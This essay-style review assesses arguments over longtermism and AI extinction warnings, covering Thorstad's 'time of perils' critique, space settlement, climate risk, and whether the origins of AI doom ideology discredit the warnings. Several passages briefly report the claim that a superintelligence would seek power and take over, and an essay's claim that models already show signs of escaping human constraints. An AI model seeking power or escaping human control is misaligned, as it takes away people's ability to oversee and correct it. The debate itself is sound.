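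Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But a government that already represents a twentieth of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it came to act for everyone. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he replies that new technology causes most of the risk. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

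Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be shown to be true, only to have a reasonable chance of being true. This is a difficulty for Thorstad, because a one in ten chance of gaining 160 centuries is still worth 16 centuries. But the blogger then gives a 0.01 per cent chance to a future of 10⁵² happy people, which makes cutting the risk by one part in 10²⁰ worth 10²⁸ lives. Thorstad calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit", which is also the subtitle of *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. With numbers this large, an objection that lowers the result a hundredfold, or even a millionfold, makes no difference to the conclusion. Becker complains about this unstable arithmetic, and he is right not to trust it.

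The most concrete reason to expect safety is that humanity might settle space. Ćirković, Becker's critic in Belgrade, has long argued that this is the only way for humanity to survive in the long run. Thorstad replies that settlements would protect people mainly from natural disasters, which make up a tiny part of the total existential risk that Ord estimates. He finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that takes over the Earth and is then thwarted by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements might not protect people from a pathogen either, since it could travel by spaceship.

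A commenter under Del Río Rodríguez's post argues that living on more than one planet makes extinction much less likely. If two planets each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per year, the chance of both dying in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. The commenter adds that an advanced civilisation could probably found new settlements faster than it lost old ones. A forum user called Arepo, replying to Bentham's Bulldog, calls this "security in numbers".

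The assumption that the risks are independent matters a great deal here. If ten settlements each have a 10 per cent chance of being lost over some period, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 10⁻¹⁰. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of something that destroys them all together, such as a war between them or a hostile AI, raises the chance of losing everything to about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times higher. Ten settlements are still about a hundred times safer than one, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the first four. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, which models many settlements that die out and get replaced, treats their risks as fully independent. The commenter acknowledges the problem but thinks that shared dangers would fade as settlements multiplied, which may be true of colonies light years apart. Thorstad replies that such colonies are many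 millennia away, and that the time of perils has to be short.

Becker's pessimism about Mars matters more here than it did against Ord's basic case. Longtermists who care about the next 10,000 years don't need space settlement, but those who need the risk to stay near zero for a billion years probably do, unless a friendly superintelligence removes the danger instead. The reply to Torres said that longtermists could accept a civilisation that never leaves the Earth, but Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, says they should not.

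### Climate change and disasters short of extinction

Becker thinks Ord and MacAskill underrate climate change. He writes that they are "out of step with the scientific mainstream opinion" on what extreme warming could do to civilisation, and cites the scientists Luke Kemp and Andrew Watson in particular. A commenter who checked his notes found that one cites a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book and another cites an article by Torres, who had contacted several leading researchers. Neither source is a survey of climate science. Del Río Rodríguez, who admits he lacks the expertise to settle the matter, suspects that Kemp and Watson belong to a school of research focused on collapse and worst cases.

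Becker's sentence is about civilisation, but the critics mostly defend the view that warming is very unlikely to kill everyone. Ord doesn't look complacent about that risk. One commenter guessed that his 1 in 1,000 was much higher than the median expert's estimate for extinction, and another recalled that Thorstad thought it far too high. As for civilisation, a commenter who had talked to people at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, reported that they thought the world economy was likely to shrink in the medium term unless emissions fell soon. As far as the people in the discussion knew, nobody had surveyed climate scientists on the chance of an existential catastrophe. Becker has not shown that there is a mainstream opinion that Ord and MacAskill depart from.

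Ord's category of existential catastrophe complicates this because it includes more than extinction. If warming returned humanity to pre-industrial life and the survivors could never rebuild, perhaps because their ancestors had burned all the accessible coal, that would count even though billions of people might live on.

Becker also complains that once longtermists call a threat existential, no lesser threat can ever outweigh it. The commenter who defended space settlements denies that longtermism implies this, and offers some rough arithmetic. Suppose that each year carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that sends civilisation back to the technology of 1945 or earlier, and that humanity needs another 80 years to become safely spread out. Its chance of getting there is 92 per cent. After one such setback, with the easiest fuel and minerals gone, it might need 320 years, which would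 lower its chance to 73 per cent, or in a bad case 1,600 years, which would lower it to 20 per cent. A disaster that nearly everyone's descendants survive could therefore reduce humanity's chance by anything from a fifth to more than three quarters.

The inputs are guesses, as the commenter says, but they show that a longtermist can rank climate change much higher than Ord does without giving up longtermism. Arepo similarly concludes that longtermists' priorities should move closer to those of the rest of society. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report published with the supplementary materials to MacAskill's book, makes the related point that economists who refuse to discount people's welfare merely because it lies in the future tend to favour more aggressive climate action.

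None of this arithmetic accounts for who suffers. MacAskill calls it a "colossal injustice" that the countries least responsible for warming bear most of the harm, but Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) says the paragraph containing that phrase is the only place in his book where he confronts injustice. Readers who share Becker's politics will consider this omission more serious than a wrong probability.

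Becker ends the chapter by urging people to attend to the present world and the people in it. Effective altruists who work on global poverty already do much of that, so Del Río Rodríguez strongly objects to how little the chapter says about them. Becker's best argument against longtermism came, in a way, from the movement he is criticising. Thorstad published it as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, which had its offices in Trajan House, the building Becker visited for the chapter.

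## Does a shared ideology discredit the warnings about AI?

Fear of AI does not depend on longtermism. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they care about people alive today as well as the long-term future. They think holding off on superintelligence is best for both. Becker therefore needs a different argument against them. He argues that fear of AI comes from the same ideology as hope for it, and that people who spread the fear help the companies they want to stop.

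### A common source

Yudkowsky's life is the best evidence that the hope for superintelligence and the fear of it are related. As a young man he wanted to bring about superintelligence, and in 1998 he wrote of humanity and the machines, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou quotes the line in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* and recounts what followed. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the singularity. He later decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default, and the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became the main source of that warning.

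The same circle helped start the AI industry. Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were founding the AI company DeepMind, spoke at a conference that Yudkowsky organised. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel. Thiel, who also helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, put $2.25 million into DeepMind.

Becker also traces the ideology to Christian apocalyptic movements. One parallel is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI forever torments everyone who knew it might exist but did not help build it. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion, points out another in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Preachers of the end times usually promise that the faithful will survive, and people who predict an AI apocalypse usually promise survival if engineers can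 give the machine human values.

The charge of eugenics is more serious and harder to assess. Gebru and Torres, who coined TESCREAL, say that the movements share a hierarchical view of human intelligence that eugenicists held before them. Wood, who defends the warnings, agrees that Nick Bostrom has made "shocking statements" about race and ability. He also sees "blatant links" between Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the 1909 Futurist manifesto by Filippo Marinetti, whose politics he calls proto-fascist. But Andreessen is an enthusiast for AI, so his debt to Marinetti is much more relevant to optimism about AI than to the warnings.

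### From LessWrong to Washington

Becker spends only a page or so on how these ideas reached the US government. The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a fuller account in his review of the book. He says that rationalists and longtermists who thought the singularity was near persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley that they could not trust commercial companies to get it right, and then founded OpenAI as a nonprofit for that reason. Its researchers later found that language models improved with more data and more chips, and these cost so much that OpenAI needed commercial backers. Some of the staff left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risks more seriously. Sceptics on OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and lost their own seats when he returned with Microsoft's support.

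Farrell also describes how the companies came to shape what everyone else knows. They have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced models can do. He cites research by Ilan Strauss and others suggesting that Google DeepMind's papers alone receive more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined.

In Washington the ideas combined with fear of China. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, warned shortly before leaving office that it would be "catastrophic" if China rather than the United States controlled AI's "potentially god-like powers". Farrell writes that prominent people in the administration expected something like Vernor Vinge's singularity soon, and he considers this the main reason they denied China the best chips. In his account, they thought that if America could stay ahead for a couple of years, its AI would start to improve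 itself and China would never catch up. His evidence is off-the-record conversations, which readers cannot check, and rivalry with China would have given officials a reason to restrict chips anyway. Still, given how Sullivan talked, this thinking very likely had some effect on the policy.

Farrell is less scornful of the visions than Becker is in his interviews. He compares them to the Calvinism in Max Weber's account of capitalism, in which fear of damnation drove people to work hard and accumulate the capital that the modern economy needed. The dream of eternal life may similarly have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive. Farrell is unsure about this, though he concludes that the ideology has "fueled important technological advances". If so, the resulting machines could be powerful even if the ideology is false.

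### Who gains from talk of doom

Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Atlantic in September 2025, under the headline *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*. In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, he wrote that people who forecast extinction "serve the same interests" as people who expect superintelligence to solve every problem. He calls the pair earnest but wrong, and says they fail to make a scientific case. He thinks they are useful to the industry because saying a machine could kill everyone makes it sound worth owning.

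The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the charge more harshly in their book *The AI Con*, writing that for some people who sign public statements about extinction, the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. Johnson adds the example of a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, scenes that Amazon evidently did not expect to put customers off.

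There is good historical evidence for part of this criticism, that warnings about AI have sped up its development. Altman once wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI" than anyone else. One way Yudkowsky did so was by introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who invested in the company. But a warning can have this effect and still be true, just as a geologist can be right to oppose drilling in a wetland even if the warning tells drillers where the oil is.

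The industry's behaviour suggests that it does not welcome every kind of doom talk. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, which would ruin the companies. Konstantinou notes that company leaders have called for regulation in general, while many of them resisted specific attempts such as California's SB 1047. Thiel, Yudkowsky's early funder, has said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", according to the New Statesman (2025). The companies may like fear as long as it stays vague. Johnson compares Yudkowsky to Jonah, whose prophecy of destruction made his listeners more devoted. But Jonah's warning worked, because the people of Nineveh did what his God wanted and their city survived.

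Becker's account of motives has also shifted. He told Hendrix that the billionaires "really, really believe" in their ideas about the future, but in The Atlantic he described many of the loudest voices on AI as grifters. A reviewer at 3 Quarks Daily asked whether the billionaires hold these beliefs literally. That is a good question to ask about Altman. He has said that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime, and people rarely talk that way about a disaster they vividly expect.

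There is better evidence that the staff are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote in a letter that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay by the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) that is very hostile to the rationalists, quotes the letter. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, says his sources have increasingly convinced him that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. This evidence counts against Becker's claim to Hendrix that such ideas were much less popular among tech workers than among their bosses, and even more against the view that the fear is only advertising.

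### What an idea's origin can show

Anyone who wants to use the shared ideology against the warnings needs an argument like this:

1. The warnings that AI could destroy humanity come from the ideology of technological salvation.
2. That ideology is unscientific and serves the interests of the people who hold it.
3. Governments and the public can therefore disregard the warnings.

An essay published by the Social Science Research Council comes close to saying outright that the history of such warnings discredits them. The writer compares AI doom with earlier prophecies and concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy". Becker is more careful, since he also argues that the evidence for the warnings is missing, but that argument has to succeed without relying on the history.

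Philosophers call the mistake in the third step the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Johnson mentions a good counterexample. In the early 1960s Arthur C. Clarke published a story in *Playboy* in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious and humanity goes extinct. Tim Berners-Lee later said that the story had helped inspire the World Wide Web, which works despite its partly fictional inspiration.

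A resemblance to religion proves little either, because anyone who warns of an avoidable disaster tells people to change their ways or suffer. Becker does so himself when he calls climate change "an existential threat to human civilization". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which examines why so many people expect technology to destroy civilisation, still accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately.

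The origin of a claim matters when the claim rests on somebody's word. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent without a calculation to support it, so his record is relevant. He once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls this prediction but adds that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

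Bayes' theorem, a favourite of the rationalists, shows how much a bad record should count. After someone gives a warning, the odds of danger should be

odds before × P(warning if there is danger) / P(warning if there is none).

Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. If Yudkowsky is twice as likely to give his warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing it raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. If he would give it in either case, she stays at 5 per cent. Becker's history of the movement could reasonably persuade her that he would give it in either case, but it cannot take her below 5 per cent, because a warning he would give regardless of the danger is not evidence of safety.

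Origins also matter when funding determines who gets heard. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 100 might think AI is very dangerous. If donors paid 50 of them and 10 of the others to speak in public full time, five of every six experts the public heard would be alarmed, although nine in ten researchers were not. Farrell gives grounds for suspecting something like this. He cites research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists built up the field of AI safety around their own concerns. But commercial money can distort the picture in both directions. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) says that a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. A company selling shares wants investors to think its technology is enormously powerful, but it would also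 like regulators to think it is safe.

These distinctions help with Wood's complaint that Becker dismisses people's views on AI because of their errors on other subjects. As Wood tells it, Becker sets aside Bostrom's views on superintelligence because of what Bostrom said about race, and Musk's because Musk is naive about Mars. Becker has a point about Musk. Someone who badly underestimates one engineering problem may misjudge another, so Musk's word on AI should count for less. Bostrom's case is different because he is known for arguments, which readers can check.

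Becker could answer that if Bostrom ranks races and machines on the same imaginary scale of intelligence, then his remarks about race and his argument about AI rest on the same assumption. This is the best use of the history of eugenics, because it identifies a faulty premise instead of a disreputable origin. It would weaken any argument that depends on such a scale, but Wood's warning about systems that people can neither understand nor control doesn't depend on one.

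Konstantinou answers Yudkowsky and Soares on the merits. They argue that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to seek power, since power helps with almost anything. Konstantinou replies that they treat seeking some power as if it meant seeking as much as possible. He wants to cross the street, and conquering the city would make that slightly easier, but he feels no urge to do it. A defender could say that a far more capable machine might find conquest easy. Both arguments are about how an AI would behave, and neither depends on anyone's funding.

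### Fear without the faith

The first premise is also too simple, because many people hold one part of the bundle without the rest. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. They complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", though they agree that Yudkowsky is its central figure. Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky's book for Asterisk, mentions the "millions of words of internecine AI safety debates" that most readers have not had to read.

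Konstantinou strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky's transhumanism but thinks that dismissing the warning would be a mistake. He is more afraid that engineers will succeed in controlling very powerful AI and that it will then serve a handful of executives, investors and military leaders. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, published in Current Affairs, argues that AI risks catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power. This argument is close to Becker's politics and does not depend on any idea of salvation.

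Governments and academics have taken similar positions. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect human institutions to set the pace of change.

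Becker can reply that these people got the idea from the companies. Philip Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the extinction story is "imposed by the AI industry itself". Becker told Hendrix that he knew little about China but had heard that ideas about AGI and the singularity had some acceptance there. Even the phrase "intelligence explosion" is an import from the British mathematician I. J. Good.

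Some evidence could distinguish the two explanations. If the fear is mainly spreading outward from Silicon Valley, it should be strongest among officials and academics with ties to the companies or their funders, and it should usually come with other parts of the ideology, such as a belief in uploaded minds. It should also change little in response to what AI systems do. If people are reaching the conclusion for themselves, concern should rise after incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, including among people with no such ties, and fall when independent tests are reassuring. The *Qiushi* essay, which refers to the behaviour of existing models, fits the second explanation a little better, though one essay can't settle the question.

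Even if Becker is right on this point, it discredits the warnings less than he might hope, because correct ideas also spread from a few people. If a hundred officials all learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky, their agreement adds no independent evidence to his view, but it doesn't make his argument any weaker.

### Three wishes and a treaty

Becker's claim that problems such as climate change need political solutions rather than more intelligence does not depend on any of this. Becker told Hendrix that even if Altman got the superintelligence he wants to ask for three wishes, it could solve global warming only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that."

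This is a good objection to Altman, though it draws the line between technical and social problems too sharply. Cheaper clean energy makes a climate agreement easier to reach, because fewer voters have to give something up. The objection is much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who now want governments to agree on a ban and enforce it. That is a social solution to what they regard as the greatest problem facing humanity. Konstantinou finds it remarkable that Yudkowsky, who calls himself a "small-l libertarian", has ended up demanding global regulation.

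Del Río Rodríguez objects that Becker is asking a movement to adopt his politics. The objection is partly fair, because a reader can believe that climate change is a political problem without sharing all of Becker's politics. In a line that Hendrix quoted to him, for example, Becker writes that getting rid of billionaires would help give politics the stability that prosperity needs. But a movement that chooses which problems deserve money has already made a political choice, and Becker is entitled to dispute it.

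Critics also say that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined others in a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A writer in Noema feared that the statement would distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Six days after Coxon resigned, Natasha Lennard (2026) made a similar case about data centres and AI weapons in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

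Whether this happens depends on whose attention is at stake. Officials have limited time, and if Farrell is right about the chip controls, the Biden administration spent a good deal of it preparing for a singularity. Newspaper readers are less constrained. Lennard responded to the news about doom by writing about data centres, and someone who came to her article worried about extinction may have left worried about both. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to Cory Doctorow, another critic of the industry, also treats present and future concerns as compatible. It praises Doctorow's analysis of who controls AI today and objects only to his treating it as evidence that the catastrophic risk is imaginary.

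People with different fears could also want the same law. Konstantinou imagines an alliance of those who worry about jobs, the environment and extinction, since all of them might like the companies to slow down. He thinks it would break over Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium, which governments would enforce, if necessary, by destroying rogue data centres, even at the risk of war with a nuclear state. This policy may look reasonable to someone who thinks doom is 99.5 per cent likely, but it looks insane to someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. Becker lists nuclear war among the neglected dangers, so he has a strong reason to argue with Yudkowsky about how likely doom is.
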